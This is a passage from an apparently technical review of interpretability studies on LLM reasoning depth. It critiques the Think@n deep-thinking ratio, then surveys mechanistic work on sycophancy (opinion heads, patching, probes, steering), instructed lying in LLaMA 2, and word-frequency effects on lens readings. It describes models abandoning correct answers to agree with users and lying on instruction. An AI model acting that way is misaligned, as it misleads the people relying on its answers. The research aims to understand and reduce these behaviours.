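| | Half chosen by ratio (Think@n) | 94.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Single response | 81.2 | 86.3 | 55.7 | 66.9 |
| | Vote among all 48 | 86.7 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 67.8 |
| | Half chosen by self-certainty | 86.7 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| | Half chosen by ratio (Think@n) | 90.0 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 69.7 |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote in all eight cases and generated about half as many tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the average number of tokens generated per problem fell from 307,600 to 155,400.

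The saving comes from stopping half of the responses after 50 tokens, and any rule for choosing which half to stop would save about as much. The comparison doesn't include a vote among 24 responses picked at random, which is needed to tell whether the ratio chooses better than chance. Majority votes usually improve little when the number of responses goes from 24 to 48, so a random half might also have come close to the full vote.

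The accuracy gains are also small. Each of the mathematics competitions has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Think@n never beat the full vote by more than about one problem, and its lead on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B was 2 points. The paper reports the full vote's accuracy in that comparison as 92.7%, but elsewhere reports 90.0% for the same benchmark and the same amount of compute. This 2.7-point difference is larger than Think@n's lead.

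Think@n could improve accuracy even if the ratio were not a good measure. Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, show that voting amplifies weak signals. When the right answer and the most popular wrong one have almost equal support, a score only slightly better than chance can change the result. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, they gave more confident responses more weight in the vote. Confidence scores from full responses raised accuracy by 1.71 points on average. Scores from only the first 4,096 tokens raised it by 0.91 points, although they were barely better than chance at telling right responses from wrong ones.

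### What the first 50 tokens can show

Chen and colleagues chose 50 tokens after trying several lengths on AIME 2025. Accuracy was 94.7% with 50 tokens, between 92.0% and 92.7% with 100 to 2,000, and 94.0% with the whole response. These scores all fall within one problem of each other, so 50 tokens did about as well as the whole response, and the slightly higher score is probably luck. Because they picked the length on AIME 2025, the Think@n result on that benchmark may be a little too high.

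An average response in this test had about 6,400 tokens, so the first 50 are less than 1% of it. The paper prints parts of two responses from GPT-OSS-120B to a geometry problem, and the first 50 tokens of each restate the problem. At that point, the model has done almost none of the reasoning whose effort the ratio is supposed to measure.

The ratio of deep-thinking tokens in the opening might still predict success, because it could reflect how well the model has understood the problem or a style of opening that tends to lead to better solutions. Or it may not predict much, if voting among any half of the responses would have worked about equally well. In all of these cases, it doesn't measure the effort that goes into the rest of the response. If the ratio for the whole response predicts success no better than the ratio for the opening, it may depend on the same kind of cue.

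Ren and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt, though they tested confidence scores and not the ratio. They measured how well self-certainty separates right from wrong responses to the same problem. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 over the last 2,048 tokens of the response and 0.55 over the first 4,096. They found almost no signal in the first one or two thousand tokens. If self-certainty behaves similarly in GPT-OSS-120B, choosing responses by self-certainty over their first 50 tokens was close to choosing at random, which makes it a weak baseline for Think@n. The ratio would have to separate right from wrong responses within 50 tokens, although self-certainty doesn't do so until much later. That is possible, but one benchmark of 30 problems is weak evidence for it.

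### Ratio and effort

Raising the reasoning-effort setting in GPT-OSS makes the model reason for longer and improves its accuracy. In GPT-OSS-120B, it also lowered the ratio on both AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, whereas a measure of effort should have gone up.

A higher ratio of deep-thinking tokens goes with better accuracy within one reasoning setting, but with worse accuracy across settings. Chen and colleagues report this in an appendix and suggest that higher settings shift computation from depth to length, so that each token needs less revision. They add that longer responses increase the ratio's denominator, but this lowers the ratio only if the extra tokens are less often deep, which still needs explaining. They conclude that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings. This restriction is sensible, but it gives up much of the claim that the ratio measures effort.

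One of the two responses to the geometry problem reached the right answer, 293, in 3,725 tokens and had a ratio of 19.0%. The other took 27,724 tokens, had a ratio of 13.9%, and ended by guessing 207. The successful response therefore had about 710 deep-thinking tokens, and the failed one about 3,850. If each deep-thinking token is a unit of effort, the model put over five times as much effort into the failed response, even though its ratio was lower. The ratio favours the efficient solution, which is useful, but we would normally call that a measure of efficiency rather than effort.

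Nor can the ratio measure computation per token, since every token passes through every layer.

### Later measurements

Several studies from 2026 have measured the share of tokens that settle late, but none repeats the correlation between that share and accuracy. They mainly show how much the share depends on the model and on the rule for counting a token as late.

The closest study is *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* by Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026). They used three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and kept Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 and cut-off of 85%. They applied the final normalization and required the divergence to stay below the threshold. Between 46% and 76% of all tokens counted as deep, compared with 14% and 19% in the two responses that Chen and colleagues print. Requiring the divergence to stay below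 the threshold is a stricter rule that can only delay settling, so it may account for some of the gap, but the models, tasks and possibly the normalization also differ.

The two studies also differ in which kinds of token settle late. In a response that Chen and colleagues plot, words such as "and" and "is" tend to settle early, while answers and the tokens after operators like "=" settle late. Yauw and colleagues found that most of the deep tokens were spaces, punctuation and function words such as "the". Their result casts doubt on depth as a measure of reasoning effort, since a comma seems unlikely to need more thinking than a number.

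Yauw and colleagues conclude that too many tokens count as deep for the ratio to be informative on its own. They suggest combining it with a measure that picks out tokens whose final hidden state carries an unusual amount of information about the correct answer. These tokens were often words like "So", "Wait" and "First", and made up only 1 to 3% of all tokens. Depending on the model and the task, 63 to 94% of them were deep, which the researchers take as evidence that the important tokens are also the ones that need deep computation. But around half to three quarters of all tokens counted as deep, so a random selection would also have contained many deep tokens, and the lowest figures may be no better than chance.

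Other rules for deciding when a token has settled give different results. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) recorded the layer at which the top-ranked token stops changing in six models. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. The median token in GPT-OSS-20B settled at 87% of the depth, so by this rule more than half of its tokens would be deep-thinking tokens regardless of what it was writing. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' rankings for the same model.

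*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) compared ways of measuring settling depth on planning tasks. In MiniMax-M2, predictions read through the logit lens settled at 89 to 94% of the network's depth when measured by KL divergence, and only at the very end when measured by overlap in top-ranked tokens. The cosine similarity of hidden states gave a depth of 26 to 47%. The paper interprets these results to mean that the model builds its features early and spends the remaining layers refining them. On this view, late settling is a normal part of producing output and doesn't necessarily mean that a token was difficult.

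*GDTR* (Cho, Kang and colleagues) adapts the idea to Evo 2 7B, a model trained on DNA, where each token is one letter of the genome. It compares each layer's hidden state with the final layer's after normalization. Splice sites, which mark where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's transcript, settled about two layers earlier than their surroundings, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. If late settling meant effort, the model would be spending less effort on some of the most important positions in a gene. A simpler explanation is that splice sites are easy to recognize because their sequences are short and distinctive. *GDTR* uses depth only to show where in the network a biological pattern becomes stable, which requires no assumption about effort.

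## Sycophantic answers: where the user's opinion takes effect

The deep-thinking ratio summarizes thousands of tokens, but most studies of sycophancy examine only the position where the answer begins, comparing the same question with and without a user's opinion. Because only the opinion changes, the two runs can't differ in difficulty or subject, unlike the contaminated and clean exam problems. An early study found that a model shifts towards the user's answer in its late layers, and concluded that those layers override the model's knowledge. A more recent study found that the opinion takes effect several layers before the logit lens can show it, and that honest answers appear just as late as sycophantic ones.

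### A late turn towards the user's answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of similar size on MMLU. Before each question they put a sentence, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that named one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

This average overstates how often a user's opinion overrides a model's knowledge, because it covers all the questions, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. The seven models also include older ones such as Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, which do little better than guessing on MMLU and so have little knowledge to override.

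Wang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. Up to about layer 10, neither the correct option nor the user's was clearly ahead, whether or not the user gave an opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the correct option pulled ahead if the user gave no opinion, but the user's option did if they gave one. They describe this as a structural override of learned knowledge.

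Its curves plot a Decision Score, which rescales the four options' logits at each layer:

DS(x) = (l(x) − min) / (max − min + ε)

Here l(x) is the logit of option x, min and max are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The top option always scores 1 and the bottom one 0, however close their logits are. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and so do logits of 0, 5, 10 and 15. In the first case, every option has a probability of about 25%, and in the second, the top option has over 99%.

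A meaningless difference in an early layer therefore counts as much as a firm decision in the last one. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, because the noise favours different options on different questions. But a tiny difference that is always in the same direction would remain after averaging and look like a strong preference. The score is a better measure of how consistently a layer ranks an option first than of how strongly the layer favours it.

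The curves also don't fit an override very well. Wang and colleagues themselves note that when the user gives an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". If so, the late layers had no leading answer to override.

Their patching experiment doesn't show where the opinion takes effect either. They patched the layer where the lens readings of the two runs differed most, which in Llama was layer 32. Replacing the hidden state there with the one from the run without an opinion cut sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse replacement raised it to 47%. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that late layers cause sycophancy. But layer 32 is presumably the last one, so the patch just swaps the answers of the two runs and would have worked equally well if the opinion had taken effect in layer 5.

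### Honest answers appear just as late

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, repeated the lens measurement on three models with a stricter choice of questions. They took 2,476 science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own and still answered correctly when they swapped the letters or the texts of the options, which rules out a memorized letter. At least one wrong opinion also had to change the model's answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for 32.8% of the questions that passed the earlier checks.

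Whether or not the user gave an opinion, all four letters had a probability near 25% before layer 17. From that layer, the probability of the user's answer rose sharply when the user had given an opinion, much as in the earlier study. When the user had not, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply instead.

A third study shows the same coincidence without remarking on it. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, used medical exam questions, each followed by a hint such as that a board-certified physician thinks the answer is B. With the logit lens, they looked for the layer from which the hinted letter leads the correct one by at least 0.05 in probability and never loses that lead. They interpret it as the layer where the authority's opinion overrides the correct answer. In the two models that both studies tested, it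 is the layer at which the correct answer first becomes readable when nobody has offered an opinion:

| Model | Layers | Correct answer readable, no opinion (Chen and colleagues) | Wrong hint takes the lead (Joswin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 28 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 18 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | not tested | 29 |

The match suggests that the hinted answer takes the lead at this layer because the model starts to select an answer there, whatever the answer is. The exactness of the match may be partly luck, since studies can number layers differently. The multiple-choice format may also explain some of the lateness, because it makes the model convert its answer into a letter.

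So in these models, settling depth can't be used to distinguish sycophantic answers from honest ones. Researchers who examined only the sycophantic runs would have found late settling and could easily have mistaken it for a sign of sycophancy.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

The logit lens detects only information in output-ready form, so the user's opinion could already be present before layer 17 in some other form. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish two steps. In opinion registration, the model writes information about the user's opinion into the hidden state at the last position, in a form the lens can't detect. In answer retrieval, it writes an answer there in output-ready form.

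To separate the two steps, they needed a prompt where the answer changes for a reason other than an opinion. For example, suppose the correct answer to a question is helium, labelled D, and hydrogen is labelled B. In the plain run, the model answers D. In the second run, the user says the answer is B, and the model agrees. The third run contains no opinion, but the letters for helium and hydrogen are swapped, so the model correctly answers B. The answer changes from D to B in both altered runs, but only the second run involves sycophancy.

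Chen and colleagues then copied the hidden state at the last position from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time. They measured how far this brought back the original answer:

recovery = (Δpatched − Δaltered) / (Δplain − Δaltered)

Δ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the altered run's answer. Suppose D's logit is 6 higher than B's in the plain run and 4 lower when the user suggests B. If D's logit is 1 higher than B's after the patch, recovery is (1 + 4) / (6 + 4), or 0.5.

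With swapped letters, recovery in Llama stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. A patch before layer 17 has almost no effect because the last position doesn't hold the answer yet, and the later layers still fetch it from the swapped prompt. With the user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. By then, the last position must already contain something that pushes the model towards the user's answer, even though the lens shows four equally likely letters for several more layers.

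The prompts with an opinion contain an extra sentence, so this early effect might reflect only the presence of an opinion, not which answer it names. Chen and colleagues' work on individual attention heads makes that explanation unlikely.

### A few early heads carry the opinion

They patched the output of one head at a time, again at the last position. In layers 17 and above, largely the same heads mattered when the user gave an opinion as when the letters changed, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.85. These heads seem to retrieve answers in general. Below layer 17, the correlation was 0.26, and some heads, which the paper calls opinion heads, mattered only when the user gave an opinion. Probes on the outputs of these early heads could decode the wrong answer the user had named, but did poorly at decoding the correct answer.

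In Llama, patching the four strongest opinion heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The share started at 100% because the set included only questions the model had answered sycophantically. Setting a single head's output to zero raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the user stated a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 when the user stated none. The signal is more spread out across heads in the other two models. Patching ten heads reduced sycophancy to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, and zeroing a single head raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by at most 16 to 18 points.

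A head that responds to "B" might be tracking the letter rather than the user's opinion, so Chen and colleagues also tested the model on TriviaQA, where it answers in its own words instead of choosing a letter. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as on MMLU. The overlap was also eight of ten when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by saying "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen", and when the user stated the opinion after the model had already answered. None of Llama's ten opinion heads qualified as an induction head, so they differ from the late heads that copy labels from false worked examples.

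In another test, to find out what these heads write, Chen and colleagues moved a head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one. A retrieval head's output raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer there. An opinion head's output raised it only about a fifth as much. They conclude that an opinion head mainly writes a pointer, something like "the option the user named", and that a later layer has to look up that option in the prompt. This would explain why the lens can't read the answer from the opinion head's output.

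*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) found that the heads that decide a multiple-choice answer copy whichever option they attend to, without computing the answer. Persuasive text mainly changes which option they attend to. Restoring only these heads' attention pattern in the persuaded run counteracted much of the persuasion.

Most of this mechanism exists before instruction tuning. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same as in the instruction-tuned version. The late heads had almost identical average effects in the two versions, 0.117 and 0.118 on the recovery scale. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads averaged 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. Choosing the strongest heads of one model makes the other look weaker, but the late heads were chosen the same way and show no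 such gap. Instruction tuning therefore seems to strengthen the influence of the stated opinion without changing how the model retrieves answers.

### "Are you sure?"

Users can also push back without proposing an answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 21% of the questions and stayed right on 31%.

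Linear probes distinguished the conversations where the model gave in from those where it held firm. On Gemma's residual stream, their accuracy peaked at 99.6% at layer 15. Separate probes on each attention head showed that the signal was concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. These heads attended most to the user's doubt and to the model's own apology.

The 99.6% probe accuracy may be less impressive than it looks. In the paper's example, only the model that gives way starts its second answer with an apology. If the probes read hidden states from that part of the conversation, they could be detecting the apology rather than a decision to give way. Probe accuracy was already high in the early layers, which would fit this explanation.

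Steering is a better test of what the model uses. Genadi and colleagues pushed the hidden states away from the direction that the probe had learned, and counted how often a right first answer still turned wrong:

| Where they steered | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP sublayers | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
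| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models, although the near-perfect probe had come from the residual stream. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma reversed 35 of 86 right answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, hardly a difference. Llama's drop, from about 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, is much more convincing.

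The heads that matter when a user only asks "Are you sure?" probably do a different job from the ones that carry a stated opinion. When Chen and colleagues replaced the opinion with this question, only four of the ten strongest early heads in Llama stayed the same, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27. Several of the heads that mattered only for the question encoded the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress that answer so that another can replace it. They couldn't test this in Gemma 2 9B because it changed its answer on just 0.8% of the questions.

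Sycophancy after "Are you sure?" is therefore more likely to involve an override than sycophancy toward a stated opinion, because the right answer is already present in the conversation and in some of the attention heads when the model moves away from it. A study that pooled both kinds of sycophancy and reported one settling depth would be averaging over two processes.

### Whether the model knew better

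In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the right answer is never ahead in the sycophantic runs, and even in the honest runs no answer is ahead before layer 17. The user's opinion is already present when the model chooses an answer, and it biases that choice. So for stated opinions, the simplest version of the late-override reading, in which the right answer is ahead in the middle layers and the late layers replace it, looks wrong.

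The model could still hold the right answer at a position other than the last. In Chen and colleagues' account, the late heads of an honest run retrieve the answer from the position of the correct option in the prompt. In a sycophantic run, that position may still carry the information that the option is correct, while the heads attend elsewhere. A lens on the last position can't show this, but probing the options' own positions in both kinds of run would test it directly.

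Joswin and colleagues argue that the model's knowledge of the correct answer is gone in these cases. They trained probes on runs without a hint to identify the correct letter, then applied them to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The paper calls this active erasure.

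But in runs without a hint, the correct letter is usually also the one the model is about to output. A probe trained on these runs can't distinguish the two, and when a hint changes the output, the probe's reading changes with it. *Not Just RLHF* (2026), which put models under pressure from a simulated jury of peers, found the same collapse, to 0.5% accuracy at the last layer. It uses the more careful term "substitution" for a flip in the probe's reading.

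One of Joswin and colleagues' examples also counts against the idea that a hint erases the model's knowledge. A physician hinted at a wrong option in a question about a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis. In its written reasoning, Gemma derived the same correct urine values as it had without the hint, but then chose the physician's option, which contradicted them.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues the opposite, that the model registers the user's error and agrees regardless. Pandey ranked attention heads in twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters by how differently they respond to a user's wrong and correct opinions, then ranked them again using false and true statements with no user involved. Depending on the model, 40 to 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. When he silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, agreement with wrong opinions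 rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements changed only from 69% to 70%.

This is good evidence that the heads help the model resist wrong opinions, but weaker evidence about what happens when the model agrees with them. Before the intervention, Gemma resisted 72% of the time, so an average over all wrong opinions mostly reflects successful resistance. The error signal could have been weak or missing in the 28% of cases where Gemma agreed, and Pandey would need to show that it is just as strong there. Chen and colleagues raise the related objection that heads found by contrasting wrong opinions with correct ones probably track truth rather than the opinion.

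Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a trace of the override. The excess signal he measured in the middle layers of three models shrank as model size increased, from 127% in Gemma 2 2B to zero in Llama 3.1 70B. The shared heads still mattered in the 70B model. If an override takes place there, the logit lens doesn't show it.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) questions whether sycophancy involves deference to the user. The models it tested often shifted towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the claim came from the user. When a source that looked reliable contradicted the user, they sided with the source more often. On this account, the model treats the user's statement as evidence and gives it too much weight. Chen and colleagues' work on the base model fits this account well. When they replaced "I believe" with a bare statement that the answer is B, largely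 the same early heads carried it.

If models weigh statements as evidence, the source should matter, but studies disagree on how much the source's expertise does. Wang and colleagues found that claiming more expertise changed the sycophancy rate by at most 4.4% in any model, and that models agreed more often with "I believe" than with "they believe". Joswin and colleagues found that the effect rose steeply with expertise. A physician's wrong hint cut Llama's accuracy to 15%, while the same hint from a first-year medical student had almost no effect. They point out that Wang and colleagues assigned expertise at random, so a self-described junior in machine learning might give an opinion on high school biology. A physician's opinion on a medical question is much stronger evidence.

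### Models that reason in writing

These lens and patching results concern a model that answers immediately. A model that reasons in writing before answering can arrive at the user's answer gradually, over many sentences.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared direct answers with reasoned ones in six models. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. On questions that Qwen2.5 7B had got right when the prompt gave no user opinion, it switched to the user's answer 38% of the time when answering directly and 8% when reasoning first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, switching 8% of the time when answering directly and 17% when reasoning first.

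They trained a tuned lens for each of three open models and followed the difference

ΔL = logit(answer given without an opinion) − logit(user's answer)

A positive value means that the hidden state favours the model's own answer. They measured ΔL at every layer for the first output token, and then at ten points along the written reasoning. At the first token, ΔL was near zero in the early and middle layers and moved only in the later layers, in line with the other studies. During the reasoning, it shifted steadily in one direction. It rose from negative to positive when reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, fell when reasoning led to one, and became more negative when the model was sycophantic with or without reasoning.

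The first two patterns are close to guaranteed, because Feng and colleagues sorted the responses by their answers. A response counts as rescued if the direct answer was sycophantic and the reasoned one wasn't, so its ΔL must end positive and probably starts negative. The third pattern is more informative, because the sorting doesn't require an already sycophantic response to become more so. The gradual pace of the shifts is also a real finding.

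Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, has causal evidence. He gave four reasoning models school science questions at the end of a conversation in which the user shared a personal story and then suggested a wrong answer. The models had answered each question correctly more than half the time in a neutral setting. For every sentence of the reasoning, he let the model finish the response 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

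importance = accuracy from before the sentence − accuracy from after it

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor. If a model reaches the right answer in 16 of 20 attempts before a sentence and in 4 of 20 after it, the sentence has an importance of 0.6. In one example, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but in its fifth sentence it mentioned the tsunami and leaned towards the user's suggestion, tidal waves and sedimentation.

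Duszenko also trained probes to detect sycophantic anchors, at the end of the prompt and at the end of the anchor sentence. Guessing would give 50%:

| Model | End of the prompt | Anchor sentence |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

He concludes that the prompt doesn't determine whether the model will be sycophantic. This is too strong for three of the four models, where a probe does noticeably better than chance before the model writes anything. The rise in accuracy is also ambiguous, because by the anchor sentence the probe can use what the text says. In a related test, a classifier that saw only the words of a sentence did about as well as the probe on the 7B Qwen model and 8.7 points better on Falcon. The probe had a large lead only on Llama, where it did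 15.2 points better.

The repeated completions avoid both problems, since they measure whether the outcome is still open. If accuracy drops by half or more across one sentence, the answer was not yet settled before that sentence. The paper's count of anchors is hard to explain, though. It reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors from Llama, but its percentages imply that only about 140 responses contain a strong anchor of any kind, so each would have about ten. By the formula above, the importances along one response can't add up to more than 1. Accuracy would have to fall sharply and recover repeatedly to produce ten anchors, so the count may come from a different calculation.

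The basic finding doesn't depend on that count, and it limits what a settling depth can show. Once a model has written that it leans towards tidal waves, the final answer token mostly repeats a conclusion already in the text. Its settling depth describes this last step, so an honest response that ends by repeating its own conclusion could have the same depth.

Sometimes the user's opinion takes effect at the last step. In the ketoacidosis example, the reasoning was sound until the model picked its option. Feng and colleagues found that this kind of inconsistency was the most common pattern in sycophantic reasoning on questions with a correct answer. The text supports a different answer or none, but the model gives the user's. In such responses, measurements at the answer token could still show how the opinion took effect. A study would first have to separate these responses from the others,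 for example by having the model finish each one 20 times from just before the final answer.

### Instructed lying

When a prompt tells a model to lie, a false answer is less likely to be an honest mistake. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, instructed LLaMA 2 70B Chat to answer true-or-false questions falsely. They used probes and activation patching to trace the behaviour to five layers and, within those layers, to 46 of the model's 5,120 attention heads. Intervening on these heads made the lying model answer honestly.

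More recent work also points to small groups of heads. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched single heads and found the largest effects in layers 13 to 15. In seven models, Pandey ranked heads by their response to an instruction to lie, and 25 to 74% of the top heads were also top heads for sycophancy, so some heads seem to contribute to both lying and sycophancy.

The two tasks still differ in a way that should affect the layers where the answer settles. A user's opinion supplies an answer that the model can adopt without working out the right one. An instruction to lie doesn't, so to reliably answer true-or-false questions falsely, the model first has to determine the truth and then reverse it. In the late-override reading of sycophancy, the right answer comes first and the false one later. That order is more plausible for lying.

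Lens readings would not be enough to show that the model reverses an answer it has already worked out. *Representations in Motion* reports that the direction separating true from false rotates from layer to layer, including in role-plays that only give the model an incentive to lie, such as a salesperson who needs a high reward. A readout fitted to one layer can therefore stop distinguishing true from false a few layers later, even if the model still represents the difference. To confirm the reversal, researchers would have to patch the hidden state layer by layer, as Chen and colleagues did for opinions.

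## Word frequency, answer format and other properties that shift the settling depth

In the sycophancy studies, honest and sycophantic answers became readable at the same layer, perhaps partly because both had to be a letter. An answer's format and wording can shift its settling depth regardless of how the model reached the answer. If common words happen to appear more often in recalled answers than in guesses, recalled answers may settle earlier for that reason alone.

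In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects. They applied existing tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tracked how highly each layer ranked the tokens.

### Common words

Gupta and colleagues sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia, then cut Wikipedia passages at random points and had the models predict the next token. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, these ten made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent rose from about 10% of the top predictions in the early layers to roughly 40% at the end.

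Most of Pythia's first-layer predictions change by the final layer. The final prediction was a different token about 80% of the time when the first-layer prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens, and almost always when it was outside the top thousand.

The 20% that match make up about 15% of all predictions (20% of 75%). Only about a third of Pythia's outputs are top-ten tokens, so nearly half of these very common outputs already rank first after layer 1. A first-appearance rule would count all of them as settled at that layer, however the model arrived at them.

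Gupta and colleagues describe the early predictions as statistical guesses. After one layer, a position includes little information from its context, so a common word is the best guess.

### Whether the lens supplies the common words

A tuned lens could produce this pattern by itself. It is trained to match the model's final output, and when a hidden state contains little information about the next word, the closest match is the average output, in which common words rank highest. "The" after layer 1 might be the lens's default rather than the model's guess. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the tuned lens's early advantage comes from a vector that is the same for every input, which fits this objection.

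The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, with tokens outside the thousand most common dominating the early predictions. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing on early layers, which is plausible given the biases that Belrose and colleagues measured. But the evidence that early predictions tend to be common words therefore depends on one kind of lens.

In reply to the objection, Gupta and colleagues compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the final output, and found that the two matched. But a lens that returned the average output for every text would also pass this test. If "the" had an average probability of 5% and every other token had less, that lens would give "the" 5% for every text, which matches its average, and would always rank it first.

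They also argue that if the lens were causing the pattern, it would appear at every layer, because the lens is trained the same way for each. But if the objection is right, the pattern should fade as the hidden states come to contain more information, because the lens would need its default less.

Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They trained a new lens for Pythia in which "the" contributed a thousandth of its usual amount to the training loss, about as much as a token outside the top hundred. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so its weight in the training loss doesn't seem to be the reason. However, they show this for only one token in one model, and the other common tokens kept their full weight.

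The ordinary lens wasn't simply returning the same default token for every text either, because "the" was only the second most frequent of its early predictions too. It may instead be returning a common word that often follows the last word of the prompt. The hidden state surely still contains that last word after one layer. Whether the prediction should be attributed to the model or to the lens is partly a matter of definition.

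We don't need a lens to see that models fall back on word frequency at the output. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the unembedding of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models that approximately encodes how often each token occurs in ordinary text. They split the final hidden state into a part along this direction and a remainder, which gives

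p(token) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × context(token)

The context term comes from the remainder, and λ measures how strongly word frequency affects the prediction, from no effect at λ = 0 to its full effect at λ = 1. In Llama 3.2 3B, λ was larger for the prompt "In this world, we can find the" than for the same prompt beginning "In the Louvre". It also fell as the model read further into a coherent article, and jumped back up when the text switched to another article.

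This makes Gupta and colleagues' explanation plausible, since a hidden state in an early layer, like one from a vague prompt, contains little context. But Liu and colleagues measured λ only after the last layer, so they don't show that early layers behave the same way.

With a tuned lens, common words have an early advantage over other words. Whether the model or the lens causes this matters little for measuring settling depth. With the logit lens, the advantage may disappear or shift to other words.

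### Part of speech and position in the answer

Gupta and colleagues also grouped the predicted words by part of speech, using 100,000 prompts per category. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and prepositions and punctuation were also early. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at about layer 20. The order was similar when the researchers recorded the last layer at which a word reached the top rank, which is closer to the last-change rule.

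These words are also among the most common, so the experiment can't separate the effect of part of speech from that of frequency. The early-exit test that Gupta and colleagues offer as validation isn't an independent check, because it decodes the early layers with the same tuned lens.

A rare word can settle early if the word before it makes it easy to predict. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a model with 12 layers, "Lincoln" becomes the top prediction after "Abraham" at the first layer and stays there. In a prompt about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at the last layer. The model presumably learned both answers from its training text, so recalled answers can settle as early as the first layer or as late as the last.

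Many answers take several tokens, and their settling depth depends on which one we measure. Gupta and colleagues tested this with prompts like "The Statue of Liberty is located in", to which the answer is "New York City". They used only answers that the model got right. In Pythia, the tokens of a three-token answer first ranked top at these layers on average:

| Token | Layer |
|---|---|
| First | 27 |
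| Second | 20 |
| Third | 12 |

This makes sense, because "City" is easy to predict after "New York". The three averages cover different sets of prompts (409 for the first token and 924 for the third), so the exact gaps between them are less reliable than their order.

In Pythia, one-token answers first became the top prediction at around layer 15, well before the first token of longer answers did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a longer answer is harder because the model has to anticipate the rest. Word frequency could also explain the gap, because tokenizers tend to give common words their own token and split rarer ones.

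The difference between short and long answers disappeared when the model was wrong. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to find wrong answers that still named a fact and to mark where each one ended. Among these, the first token of a longer answer needed no more layers on average than a one-token answer. A study comparing right and wrong answers could therefore get different results depending on how many long answers it includes.

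### Option letters and other fixed labels

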